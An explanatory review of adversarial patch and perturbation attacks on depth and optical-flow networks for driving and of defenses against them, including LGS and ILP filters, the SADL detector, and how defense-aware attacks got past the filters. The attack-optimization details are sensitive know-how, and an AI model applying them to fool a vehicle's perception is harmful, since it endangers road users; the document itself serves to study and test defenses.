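# Detecting, removing and cross-checking adversarial attacks on depth and optical-flow networks

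## What do depth and flow networks compute, and what must a defense protect?

A depth network takes a camera image and estimates, for every pixel, the distance to the surface visible there. An optical-flow network takes two successive video frames and estimates how each pixel has moved from the first to the second. Cars and robots can use both to avoid obstacles. An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates the input, usually with the help of computer optimization, to make the network's output wrong. Attacks have used printed patterns, faint changes to the image and scratched lenses. Some defenses retrain or redesign the network. Others leave it unchanged and either filter the image beforehand or compare the output with a second estimate of the same scene. Engineers can add these filters and comparisons to a network they already run, but it is harder to tell whether they still protect it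 once an attacker knows how they work.

### Depth, disparity and flow

Monocular depth estimation predicts a depth map $D$, with one number per pixel, from a single camera image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines $D(u,v)$ as the distance from the camera to the first surface along the line of sight through pixel $(u,v)$. Metric networks give this distance in metres. Relative networks give it only up to an unknown scale, and sometimes an unknown offset too, so they can show that a van is in front of a house but not how far away either is. If a car follows a van at 15 m but the depth map puts the van at 60 m, an automatic brake that relies on the map may not engage when needed.

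A single image does not determine depth. A toy van close to the lens and a real van down the road can produce the same pixels, so the network's depth estimate relies on regularities in its training data. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues identify color, shadows and vertical position in the image as such regularities, and argue that relying on them leaves monocular networks open to attack.

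Stereo depth uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two images, a distant one at nearly the same position. The shift in pixels is the disparity, and for aligned cameras

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{baseline} \times \text{focal length}}{\text{depth}},$$

where the baseline is the distance between the cameras. With a baseline of half a metre and a focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian at 10 m shifts by 35 pixels and one at 50 m by 7. The network has to find the matching points, but it need not guess whether the figure is a child close by or an adult farther off. Matching can fail as well, though. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, fooled stereo networks with a camouflage texture that covers a whole object, and the printed patch of *DepthVanish* (2025) worked on an Intel RealSense, a commercial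 depth camera.

Optical flow is the two-dimensional displacement $(u,v)$ of each pixel from one frame to the next. Classical methods search for the displacement that leaves brightness unchanged, so that $I(x,y,t) \approx I(x+u,\,y+v,\,t+1)$, and require neighboring pixels to move similarly. Flow networks learn the same task from examples. When a cyclist comes out of a side street, her pixels move differently from those of the houses behind her, so a system can detect her movement before it has classified her as a cyclist. If an attack erases her flow, the system can no longer use motion to distinguish her from the background.

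### Measures of error and of detection

For flow, the usual measure is the endpoint error (EPE), the average length in pixels of the difference between two flow fields:

$$\text{EPE}(f^*, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f^*_i - f_i \rVert_2 .$$

Researchers use it to measure accuracy, with $f^*$ as the true flow, and to measure how far an attack moved the output, with $f^*$ as the network's output on the clean images and $f$ as its output under attack. A small value in the second use means little by itself, since a system that always predicted zero motion would score zero.

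Depth maps are commonly evaluated by the root mean squared error (RMSE), $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (D_i - D^*_i)^2}$, in metres. An average over the whole image can hide a dangerous local error. Suppose a network has an RMSE of 5 m on clean images, and an attack then misplaces a van by 30 m. If the van fills 0.5% of the pixels, the RMSE rises to only about 5.4 m.

Defenses that raise an alarm need other measures. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes performance in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.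 But a detector in a car has to run at one threshold. At 30 frames per second, a false positive rate of 1% per frame means 18 false alarms a minute, and a detector with a high AUC can still have that rate at the threshold where it catches most attacks.

### The attacks

An adversarial patch is a confined, often printable region of the image that an attacker has optimized to make the output wrong. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues introduced patch attacks on optical flow in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019). They pasted a small disc at the same place in both frames and adjusted its colors until the network's flow vectors pointed, as nearly as possible, opposite to those it had produced without the disc. They trained the patch on about 32,000 unlabeled frames from KITTI, a set of street recordings made from a car, and varied its position, size and angle so that it would work almost anywhere. A patch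 that is at the same place in both frames corresponds to one stuck on the windscreen, so the true flow over it is zero.

The next table gives the average EPE, in pixels, that Ranjan and colleagues measured on KITTI 2015 for patches covering different shares of the image.

| Network | No patch | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
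| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |

A patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed FlowNetC's flow estimates across about half of the image, and in many cases the estimated motion of other objects vanished entirely. The estimates from PWC-Net and SpyNet, which first compute flow on a coarse version of the image and then refine it, hardly changed. A printed patch filmed in a room also made FlowNetC's output break down, whether or not the camera moved. The output recovered when a person stepped in front of the patch.

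*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2022) helps explain why patches cause some networks to fail and not others. FlowNetC contains a correlation layer, which compares each point in the first frame with nearby points in the second to find its match. The optimized patches contained repeating patterns, which make many false matches look as good as the true one. Each point that FlowNetC compares summarizes only 31 × 31 pixels, so inside a patch the network has no other information to settle the ambiguity, and later layers spread the false signal outward. The corresponding regions are 106 pixels wide in RAFT, a later flow network, and 631 in PWC-Net. A disc of plain black and white stripes, with no optimization, raised FlowNetC's EPE from 11.50 to 46.12 at the worst position in the image, but the EPE of a version with a deeper encoder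 rose only from 9.95 to 13.08. A defense that protects FlowNetC from a patch may therefore be correcting a weakness that better designs do not have.

Depth patches behave differently. Yamanaka and colleagues trained patches to pull the estimated depth in the patch's own area toward either 3 m or 150 m, under random changes of brightness, noise, rotation and perspective. The attack worked well on one of their two target networks, including with printed patches in real scenes. It had a limited effect on the other network, which had a more complex design. There, a printed "far" patch did almost nothing near the bottom of the image and worked better near the top, apparently because that network relies heavily on vertical position to estimate depth. On both networks the error stayed around the patch, but even a local error matters if the patch is on the back of a van. Later attacks have been stronger.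 According to the review in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), one printed patch on a vehicle caused mean depth errors above 6 m in real driving video, and a texture over the whole vehicle caused errors beyond 10 m.

Attackers can also tamper with the camera, so that the disturbance travels with the victim instead of staying at one spot on the road. In an attack by He and colleagues, small, optimized scratches on the lens or its cover leave the image looking normal until a bright source such as a headlight shines through them and draws a streak across the picture. The streaks made target vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, and there is no printed object for a filter to find. Other attacks use only light. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth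 Estimation*, projected patterns onto an object until parts of it disappeared from the depth map. You, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, put infrared lamps on a moving target. Their flickering directly breaks the assumption of constant brightness, and people nearby can't see it.

A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly. The usual limit on its size is epsilon, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The depth attack in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) has an epsilon of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. With a perturbation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, Schrodi and colleagues made flow networks output any flow they chose, including the flow from an unrelated street scene. They needed the network's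 weights and the exact images it was about to receive. A single perturbation meant to work on every image had little effect on flow networks until it was large enough to see.

Depth networks may be worse off. Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, attacked six of them with both patches and reusable whole-image perturbations. For Monodepth2, the most accurate of the six on clean images, a patch over 0.5% of the image raised the RMSE from 4.91 to 5.31 m, and one over 2% raised it to 6.17 m. A perturbation at strength 0.01 did almost nothing, but at 0.05 it doubled the error to 9.85 m. As the van example shows, RMSE is a poor measure of which attack is more dangerous. The patch raised RMSE less than the stronger perturbation did, but unlike the perturbation, it needs no access to the car's computer.

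### Restoring, alarming, locating

Defending a depth or flow network can mean restoring a correct output, raising an alarm, or locating the attack. Restoring means producing roughly the depth or flow the network would have given without the attack. Raising an alarm means deciding, for each frame, whether it has been attacked. Locating means marking the pixels the attacker altered, or those whose output can no longer be trusted.

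Suppose the alarm sounds while the depth map shows the van at 60 m. The van may be at 15 m or 40 m, or the alarm may be false and 60 m correct. The alarm is the same in each case, so the car cannot use it to determine the distance. The car needs either a second source of depth or a rule for driving without one. If the rule is to brake hard, anyone with a poster that triggers the alarm can stop traffic. Knowing where the patch is helps somewhat, because the rest of the map stays usable and software can fill the gap from its surroundings. However, the filled-in depth is a guess, and when the patch covers most of the van's rear, that guess is based mostly on road and sky.

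The correct output is not always obvious, either. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) describe two views of a patch that does not move between frames. It can be treated as part of the image, in which case the correct flow over it is zero, or as part of the attack, in which case the defense should recover the motion of whatever is behind it. They avoid the choice by excluding the patch's pixels from the score. That is reasonable for flow, where the worst damage spreads beyond the patch, but for depth it would exclude most of the damage Yamanaka and colleagues caused.

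### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has neither. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) divides black-box attackers into those who can observe the victim network's inputs and outputs and those who must build the patch on a substitute network and hope it also works on the victim.

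Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defense. In a vanilla attack, the attacker optimizes against the undefended network only, even if with full white-box access to it. In a defense-aware, or adaptive, attack, the attacker optimizes against the network together with its defense. For example, a filter that blacks out any region with unusually sharp edges would catch vanilla patches, which tend to have such edges. But anyone who has read the paper describing the filter can add a penalty for sharp edges and optimize again, as Scheurer and colleagues did with two real patch filters. The vanilla test only shows that the filter catches patches made without regard to it. That is still relevant to an attacker who downloads and prints an old patch, and a defense that fails this test needs no further testing.

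A defense-aware test can also be too weak. Scheurer and colleagues recall that image-classification defenses had seemed strong because the attacks used to test them, though nominally defense-aware, did not take the defense into account effectively. The more effort goes into an adaptive attack, the stronger the evidence when a defense survives it, though survival never proves that the defense works.

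Any reported success of a defense therefore has to face four questions:

1. Which attack did the researchers use? The size and position of the patch matter, and so does the network. A result on FlowNetC alone says little about PWC-Net or RAFT.
2. How much accuracy does the defense cost on clean images? A network with a filter in front of it is a new system, and Scheurer and colleagues ask for its error on unattacked frames to appear next to its error under attack.
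3. How many false alarms does it raise, at the threshold that produced the reported detection rate? Clean test images should include glare, rain and dirty lenses, since a car will meet those far more often than it meets an attacker.
4. Did the attacker know the defense? If the answer is no, the reported protection holds only until somebody reads the paper.

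## How can a patch be found and removed?

A patch filter sits between the camera and the network. It has to identify the pixels that belong to a patch and alter them so that they no longer disrupt the network's output. Optimized patches usually contain far more abrupt color changes than a road or a car door, and the two patch filters that researchers have applied to optical flow both look for such changes. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) darkens the pixels it detects, and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) paints over them with nearby colors. A newer method, SADL, looks for traces of the patch inside the flow network and leaves the image unchanged.

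### Darkening the sharpest regions

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed LGS for image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. The method starts from the gradient, the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. For an image $x$ with horizontal direction $a$ and vertical direction $b$, its size at each pixel is

$$\lVert \nabla x \rVert = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}.$$

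LGS then rescales these values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$g = \frac{\lVert \nabla x \rVert - \lVert \nabla x \rVert_{\min}}{\lVert \nabla x \rVert_{\max} - \lVert \nabla x \rVert_{\min}}.$$

Because of the rescaling, $g$ depends on what else is in the frame. Suppose the edge of a parked car has a gradient of 0.4. If the sharpest edge in the frame has a gradient of 0.5, the car's edge gets $g = 0.8$. If a patch with a jump from black to white is added, its gradient of 1 lowers the car's $g$ to 0.4. A sharp patch therefore makes everything else in the frame look less suspicious, while in a clean frame the sharpest edge of some ordinary object gets $g = 1$.

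Next, LGS divides the map of $g$ into overlapping square blocks and takes the average of $g$ in each. Naseer and colleagues used blocks of 15 × 15 pixels that overlap by 5, and treated a block as suspicious if its average exceeded 0.1. One isolated edge will normally not lift the average of 225 pixels that far, but a patch full of edges will. Pixels outside the suspicious blocks stay as they are. Inside them, LGS multiplies each pixel's brightness by

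$$1 - \text{clip}(\lambda g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the smoothing factor and the clip keeps $\lambda g$ between 0 and 1. The blocks are there to limit the harm: darkening sharp pixels everywhere, without first selecting blocks, lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

Scheurer and colleagues, who adapted LGS to optical flow, write the block score as a sum of $g$, but their threshold makes sense only for an average, which is how Naseer and colleagues define the score. They used blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and a threshold of 0.15, so with a sum, a block would become suspicious once $g$ averaged 0.15/256, or about 0.0006. A difference of one brightness step out of 255 between neighboring pixels is already several times larger than that, so the filter would mark nearly every block in a camera image.

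The smoothing factor changed far more than the block size when LGS was applied to optical flow instead of classifiers. Naseer and colleagues got their best protection for classifiers with a factor of 2.3, while Scheurer and colleagues chose 15 for flow. The table shows what share of its brightness a pixel in a suspicious block keeps under each setting.

| Normalized gradient $g$ | Factor 2.3 | Factor 15 |
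|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 88.5% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

With a factor of 15, every marked pixel with $g$ above 1/15, about 0.067, turns black. A block becomes suspicious only if its average $g$ reaches 0.15, so its typical pixel is well above 0.067. Only the smooth parts of the block survive, and a pixel with $g = 0$ keeps its full brightness even in the middle of a patch.

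Scheurer and colleagues chose their settings by testing combinations on FlowNetC with vanilla patches. They wanted a filter that restored the flow under attack and changed it little on clean frames. Ranjan and colleagues had found that FlowNetC is the network that patches disturb most, and settings that work well on it may not work well on RAFT.

LGS did well on its original task. Naseer and colleagues tested it with the classifier Inception v3 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With no attack or filter, the classifier was right on 75.61% of them. A patch covering about 2% of the image cut accuracy to 11.00%, and one covering about 4% cut it to 0.78%. LGS raised accuracy to 70.90% under the smaller patch and 69.37% under the larger. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.05%, or about 2,300 more errors over the whole set. JPEG compression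 at quality 30 lowered accuracy on clean images by a similar amount, but raised accuracy under the smaller patch to only 45%.

These patches covered parts of the image that a classifier could do without, though. Naseer and colleagues placed them near the border, where they were least likely to cover the object. A classifier can recognize a dog with one corner of the photograph blacked out, but a flow network has to output a displacement for every pixel, including those in that corner.

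The same experiments show that a filter that removes something from every image, attacked or not, can reduce accuracy on clean images. A defense called digital watermarking finds the region that most influences the classifier and processes it. That region is usually the patch in an attacked image, but in a clean image it is the object being classified, such as a dog. With this defense, accuracy was 67.70% on images with the smaller patch and only 52.77% on clean images.

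Naseer and colleagues also ran an attack that took the filter into account. Steps such as the block threshold have no usable derivative, which makes it hard to calculate how a change to the patch would alter the output. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the filter normally but ignores its effect when calculating how to update the patch. With a 2% patch on 1,000 images, this attack succeeded 88% of the time without a defense, 18% of the time against LGS, and 75% of the time against a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the conclusion that LGS resists BPDA best among such defenses. But because the update ignores the filter, nothing in this attack steers the patch toward smoother colors, which is the obvious way to get past a test for sharpness. According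 to Scheurer and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues had already broken LGS for classifiers in 2020 with a better approximation.

### Painting over the patch

LGS leaves black shapes in the image, which have edges of their own. *Adversarial Patch Defense for Optical Flow Networks in Video Action Recognition* (Anand, Gokul and colleagues, 2020) proposed ILP as an improvement. According to Scheurer and colleagues, ILP differs from LGS in how it measures sharpness, in adding a second check on each marked pixel, and in how it treats the pixels that remain.

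ILP measures sharpness by second derivatives, or how much the gradient changes from pixel to pixel. In a smooth ramp of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, the gradient is 0.2 throughout and the second derivative is zero. At a clean edge, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, both reach 0.6. In an alternating pattern, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, the gradient is still 0.6 but the second derivative is 1.2. LGS, which uses only the gradient, cannot distinguish the alternating pattern from the edge at any single pixel, while ILP gives the pattern twice the weight of the edge and ignores the ramp. ILP therefore suits patches with fine, noisy detail and leaves gradual shading, such as the curve of a car's hood, intact.

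The next steps are those of LGS: rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, overlapping blocks, and a threshold. With blocks of 16 pixels that overlap by 8, every pixel away from the border belongs to four blocks, and one suspicious block is enough to mark it. The mask therefore spills over the edge of the patch, by up to 15 pixels if a block only just catches it. ILP corrects part of this by looking at each marked pixel again and keeping it in the mask $M$ only if its own value is high enough:

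$$M_{\text{ILP}} = M \odot \left[\, s \cdot g > t_{\text{ILP}} \,\right],$$

where $g$ is now the rescaled second derivative, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Scheurer and colleagues used $s = 15$ and $t_{\text{ILP}} = 0.5$, so a marked pixel stays in the mask if $g$ exceeds 0.033. Anand and colleagues had used $s = 10$, which puts the limit at 0.05, and a stricter block threshold of 0.25. Either way the check releases flat pixels and hardly anything else. The trunk of a tree that shares a block with a patch will lose its edges and keep its middle.

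ILP then fills the masked pixels with Telea's algorithm, a standard method of repairing scratched photographs. It works inward from the border of each hole, giving each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels within a 5-pixel radius. This works very well for scratches, but the center of a patch 100 pixels wide is 50 pixels from the nearest real pixel, so the colors used to fill it have already been averaged many times. The result looks much better than a hole left black, but it lacks the texture that a flow network matches from one frame to the next. The algorithm also treats any smooth patch pixels released by the second check as known, so the repair can spread the patch's own colors.

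Neither filter can distinguish a patch from any other finely textured surface. For example, a distant lane marking a few pixels wide may cross a 15 × 15 block from top to bottom. White paint on dark asphalt is often among the sharpest contrasts in the frame, so let $g$ be 0.8 along both edges of the line and zero elsewhere. The block's average is then $2 \times 15 \times 0.8 / 225 \approx 0.107$, just above the LGS threshold of 0.1, and the filter blacks out both edges. With the settings for flow, the average would be 0.1 against a threshold of 0.15, so the filter would leave the line intact. A double line has four edges, which would double the average and put it above the threshold.

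The filter does more damage to foliage. In sunlight a hedge alternates between bright leaves and dark gaps every few pixels, so a block can easily average 0.2. With a smoothing factor of 15, most of it then turns black. When Scheurer and colleagues filtered clean street frames, the alterations were scattered across the image and the flow estimates became less accurate. Flow networks can find matches most reliably on hedges, fences and road markings, because a point on a hedge looks different from the point next to it.

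The filter also causes a problem for optical flow that it does not cause for a classifier, because flow needs two frames and the filter treats each one separately. The blocks stay fixed to the image grid while the scene moves, and the rescaling depends on whatever is sharpest in each frame. A hedge that averages close to the threshold can therefore be black in the first frame and untouched in the second. The frames then differ as if a surface had vanished, though only the car has moved.

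Anand and colleagues did not measure any of this, because the output they were defending was an action label. Their system computes the flow in a video clip and then classifies what the person is doing. They tested only vanilla patches, which they pasted into the clips, and measured how often the final label was right. Scheurer and colleagues report that both LGS and ILP made the system more robust when FlowNetC supplied the flow, and that ILP was meant to give better accuracy than LGS.

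A correct action label is weak evidence that the optical flow is correct. A classifier that watches a whole clip can recognize rowing from the motion of the arms even when the flow in one corner is wrong, so repairing that corner would not improve its score. But a car that uses flow to detect a cyclist at the edge of the frame needs the flow there to be correct. Scheurer and colleagues therefore ask anyone defending a flow network inside a larger system to report results on the flow itself.

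### Searching inside the flow network

*Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* (Kim, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) presents SADL, which leaves the image unchanged and instead examines a flow network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute on the way to the final flow. A layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to a different kind of pattern, and each position in it corresponds to a region of the image. A patch that disturbs the flow must first disturb some of these activations, whether or not it looks sharp in the image.

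To know what is normal, SADL runs the network on $M$ clean image pairs and records every activation. For a new pair it then asks, at each position and in each channel, how many of the clean pairs produced a value at least as high. If the new activation is $a_j$, the answer is the p-value

$$p_j = \frac{\#\{\text{clean pairs with activation} \ge a_j\} + 1}{M + 1}.$$

With 100 clean pairs, an activation that exceeds its value on all of them gets a p-value of 1/101, about 0.01. An activation that is matched or exceeded on three of the pairs gets 4/101, about 0.04. On a clean input, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% should lie below 0.05. If a patch has raised many activations, more than 5% will. The test detects only unusually high activations, because one that a patch has pushed unusually low gets a p-value near 1.

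The Berk-Jones score measures how far a group of p-values departs from an even spread. Suppose the group has $N$ members and a share $q$ of them lies below a level $\alpha$. Its score at that level is

$$N \left( q \ln\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q) \ln\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha} \right),$$

and SADL uses the level that gives the highest value. Take 1,000 p-values and $\alpha = 0.05$. If 60 lie below the level where one would expect 50, the score is about 1. If 200 do, it is about 140.

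Choosing the group is difficult because nobody knows in advance which positions and channels a patch affects, and a grid of 20 × 20 positions has more than $10^{120}$ possible subsets. For a given level, SADL ranks the positions by the share of their channels with p-values below that level. The Berk-Jones score guarantees that the best subset is the top k positions in this ranking for some k, so SADL needs to check only 400 candidates.

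The same method also works for channels. SADL picks the best positions for a given set of channels, then the best channels for those positions, and repeats this until the score stops rising. This can get stuck at a solution that is good but not the best, so Kim and colleagues restart it twice from random choices.

A search this free will find some combination of stray values that looks unusual in any frame, so Kim and colleagues limit the search to a square window a third as high as the grid. They slide the window across the grid in steps of half the window's width. The highest score from any window determines whether there is an alarm, and the positions that produced that score indicate where the patch is.

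On RAFT, with patches 153 pixels wide on KITTI, an older scan that could pick any activation had an AUC of 0.52. Requiring the scan to include or exclude all channels at a position together raised the AUC to 0.90. Adding the window and the search over channels raised it to 1.00.

For each dataset, Kim and colleagues used 200 image pairs: 100 clean ones as the reference for the p-values, 50 more clean ones, and 50 with a patch. They trained separate patches for each of four networks. The table gives their results on KITTI 2015 for patches 51 pixels wide (about 0.5% of the image) and 153 pixels wide (about 4.8%).

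| Network | EPE, no patch | EPE, 51 px | EPE, 153 px | AUC, 51 px | AUC, 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 31.60 | 38.85 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.09 | 12.24 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 16.27 | 17.01 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 7.37 | 8.85 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

SADL separated large patches from clean frames almost perfectly on RAFT and FlowNetC, but its other results were much weaker. With only 50 attacked and 50 clean pairs, a detector guessing at random would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. Both PWC-Net results and the small-patch result on FlowNet2 fall in that range, and the 0.61 on RAFT is at its upper edge.

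Even an AUC of 1.00 does not establish the false positive rate. If none of 50 clean pairs sets off the alarm, the true rate could be as high as 6%, which at 30 frames per second means almost two false alarms every second. The clean pairs also came from the same recordings as the reference pairs, so the test may not cover conditions such as rain or a low sun, which would also change the activations.

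Results on MPI-Sintel, taken from a computer-animated film, were just as uneven. For large patches, the AUC was 1.00 on RAFT and FlowNet2 and 0.88 on PWC-Net, but only 0.58 on FlowNetC. Kim and colleagues' claim that SADL consistently detects more than existing methods holds for large patches on KITTI. For small patches, however, the older scan scored higher in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset, though by no more than 0.03.

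Missed small patches affect the flow more than Kim and colleagues suggest when they play down these misses. In their own measurements, the small patch raised RAFT's EPE from 5.86 to 7.37 pixels, an increase of 26%. The large patch has nine times the area but increased the EPE only about twice as much. The small patch caused 83% of the large patch's increase on PWC-Net and 93% on FlowNet2. An attacker can therefore print a smaller patch to avoid detection and lose rather little of the effect.

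SADL can also miss strong patches. Its worst failure in the study was on FlowNetC with the animated frames, where the large patch raised the EPE from 3.18 to 42.45 and the detector still did little better than chance. Kim and colleagues partly attributed this to the size of the search window, and found that SADL detected more with smaller windows. They had chosen the window to match their largest patch, but a defender does not know what size of patch to expect.

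Choosing which layer to scan raises a similar problem. Detection improved in deeper layers on FlowNetC, which agrees with Schrodi and colleagues' finding that later layers spread the false signal, but earlier layers worked better on the other three networks. SADL needs no training on attacks, but users have to test it on attacked examples to find out which layer to scan in a new network.

Once SADL raises an alarm, the positions it marks must be accurate enough to be useful. Kim and colleagues measure precision, the share of marked positions that lie on the patch, and recall, the share of the patch that SADL marks. The table lists precision, then recall.

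| Network | KITTI, 51 px | KITTI, 153 px | Sintel, 51 px | Sintel, 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| PWC-Net | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| RAFT | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.95 / 0.70 |

For a large patch on RAFT, nearly all the positions SADL marks are on the patch, but it misses about a third of the patch. On KITTI, that third covers roughly 8,000 pixels, three times the area of a small patch. A filter that erased only the marked positions could leave enough of the patch to keep disturbing the flow. To erase the rest, it would have to widen the mask, which would also erase some of the scene. For small patches on RAFT, the marks are almost always in the wrong place, so erasing the marked positions would damage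 the frame without removing the patch.

SADL flags an attack and marks a region, but it doesn't remove the patch or correct the flow. Kim and colleagues leave repair to future work. They also report no defense-aware attack. An attacker with the network's weights can compute the same activations and could penalize unusually high ones while optimizing the patch, much as Scheurer and colleagues penalized sharp edges. It is an open question how much of the patch's effect would survive such a penalty.

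### Later patch locators

Work on locating patches has since concentrated on classifiers and on object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and pedestrians. Some of it addresses the weaknesses of LGS and ILP. *Saliuitl* (2025) first decides whether a frame contains a patch. It converts a map of the network's internal features to black and white at a series of thresholds and bases its decision on the resulting images. If it detects an attack, it uses the same images to find the patches, whatever their number or shape, and inpaints them.

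Detecting a patch before filtering matters for optical flow, because LGS and ILP do much of their harm on frames that have no patch. A filter that ran only after a detection would leave the hedges and lane markings in clean frames intact, except when there was a false alarm. But *Saliuitl* tests only object detection and image classification, and a rough repair does more damage when a network outputs a value for every pixel.

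*ODDR* (2023) treats the patch as a statistical outlier within the image and simplifies the outlying regions so that the pattern loses its effect. Most of its tests are on classifiers and detectors. The depth tests use street images from KITTI, one network, MIMdepth, and one attack, a patch designed to affect the whole shape of an object.

Removing a patch is in one respect harder for depth than for flow. A filter can greatly improve flow estimates just by suppressing the patch, but the depth errors that Yamanaka and colleagues caused were at the same pixels that a filter blackens or repaints. The network then has to use whatever the filter has left of a van to estimate how far away the van is.

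## What happens when the attacker knows about the patch filter?

Anand and colleagues tested LGS and ILP on optical flow only with vanilla patches, so their results don't show whether either filter would stop an attacker who knew about it. Scheurer and colleagues tested this on seven flow networks. They optimized patches against each network alone, with LGS, and with ILP, then tried every kind of patch on all three versions. On FlowNetC, the filters stopped vanilla patches but largely failed against patches optimized with the filter in place. On the other six networks, the filters damaged clean frames so badly that it takes some work to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the filter.

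### Optimizing a patch through a filter

To improve a patch, an attacker needs to know, for each of its pixels, whether a slightly brighter or darker value would push the flow further off. For a bare network, software calculates this with the chain rule. A filter adds a factor to the calculation. If $P$ is the patch, $I$ the image containing it, $I'$ the filtered image and $L$ the loss that the attacker wants to lower, then

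$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I'} \cdot \frac{\partial I'}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial P}.$$

The middle factor comes from the filter, and in LGS and ILP it is often zero or undefined because a tiny change to one pixel almost never moves a block of pixels across the threshold. The clipping in LGS is a further obstacle. If the normalized gradient of a marked pixel drops from 0.10 to 0.09, the pixel is black before and after. The middle factor is therefore zero, although a drop to 0.06 would restore 10% of the pixel's brightness. Scheurer and colleagues found that this clipping destroyed more of the gradient information than any other step.

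Naseer and colleagues' BPDA attack on LGS had ignored the whole filter when calculating the update. Scheurer and colleagues also used BPDA, but gave each step of the filter its own stand-in derivative. They treated the selection of blocks and ILP's second check on each pixel as if these steps passed their input through unchanged. For the clip, they kept the gradient where the value lay between 0 and 1 and set it to zero elsewhere. For ILP's repainting, which is slow to run, they kept the gradient at the pixels ILP left alone and set it to zero at those it repainted.

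At a blackened or repainted pixel, then, the flow still gives the attacker no direction. To provide one, Scheurer and colleagues added a penalty on the sharpness of the patch itself:

$$L_{\text{LGS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos\angle(f_i, \check f_i) + \alpha \lVert \nabla P \rVert .$$

The first term compares the direction of the original flow $f$ with that of the attacked flow $\check f$ at every pixel outside the patch. It is 1 if every vector keeps its direction and −1 if every vector reverses. The second term measures the patch's first derivatives, or its second derivatives when the target is ILP. Because this term depends on the patch itself, not the filter's output, it also acts on blackened pixels. As the patch becomes smoother, its blocks fall below the threshold, the pixels reappear, and the first term can affect them again.

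The weight $\alpha$ was only $10^{-8}$, so the result depended heavily on which of two optimizers Scheurer and colleagues used. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Even at the largest learning rate they tried, 100, a penalty of that weight shifts a blackened pixel by about a millionth of the brightness range per update, which adds up to very little over 2,500 updates. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same step, so even a tiny penalty moves a pixel by a full step when the flow contributes no gradient.

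The search for good attack settings in Scheurer and colleagues' appendix fits this explanation. The table shows how many pixels patches from some of these settings shifted FlowNetC's flow, averaged over four patches per setting. In all the settings shown, the optimizer worked on unbounded values, which a smooth function mapped to valid colors. The attacker made each column's patches for the version of the network named in that column.

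| Optimizer and learning rate | No filter | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 100 | 76.28 | 3.44 | 3.17 |
| SGD, 10 | 61.86 | 3.98 | 11.55 |
| I-FGSM, 1 | 60.62 | 4.61 | 3.84 |
| I-FGSM, 0.1 | 57.55 | 20.70 | 54.74 |
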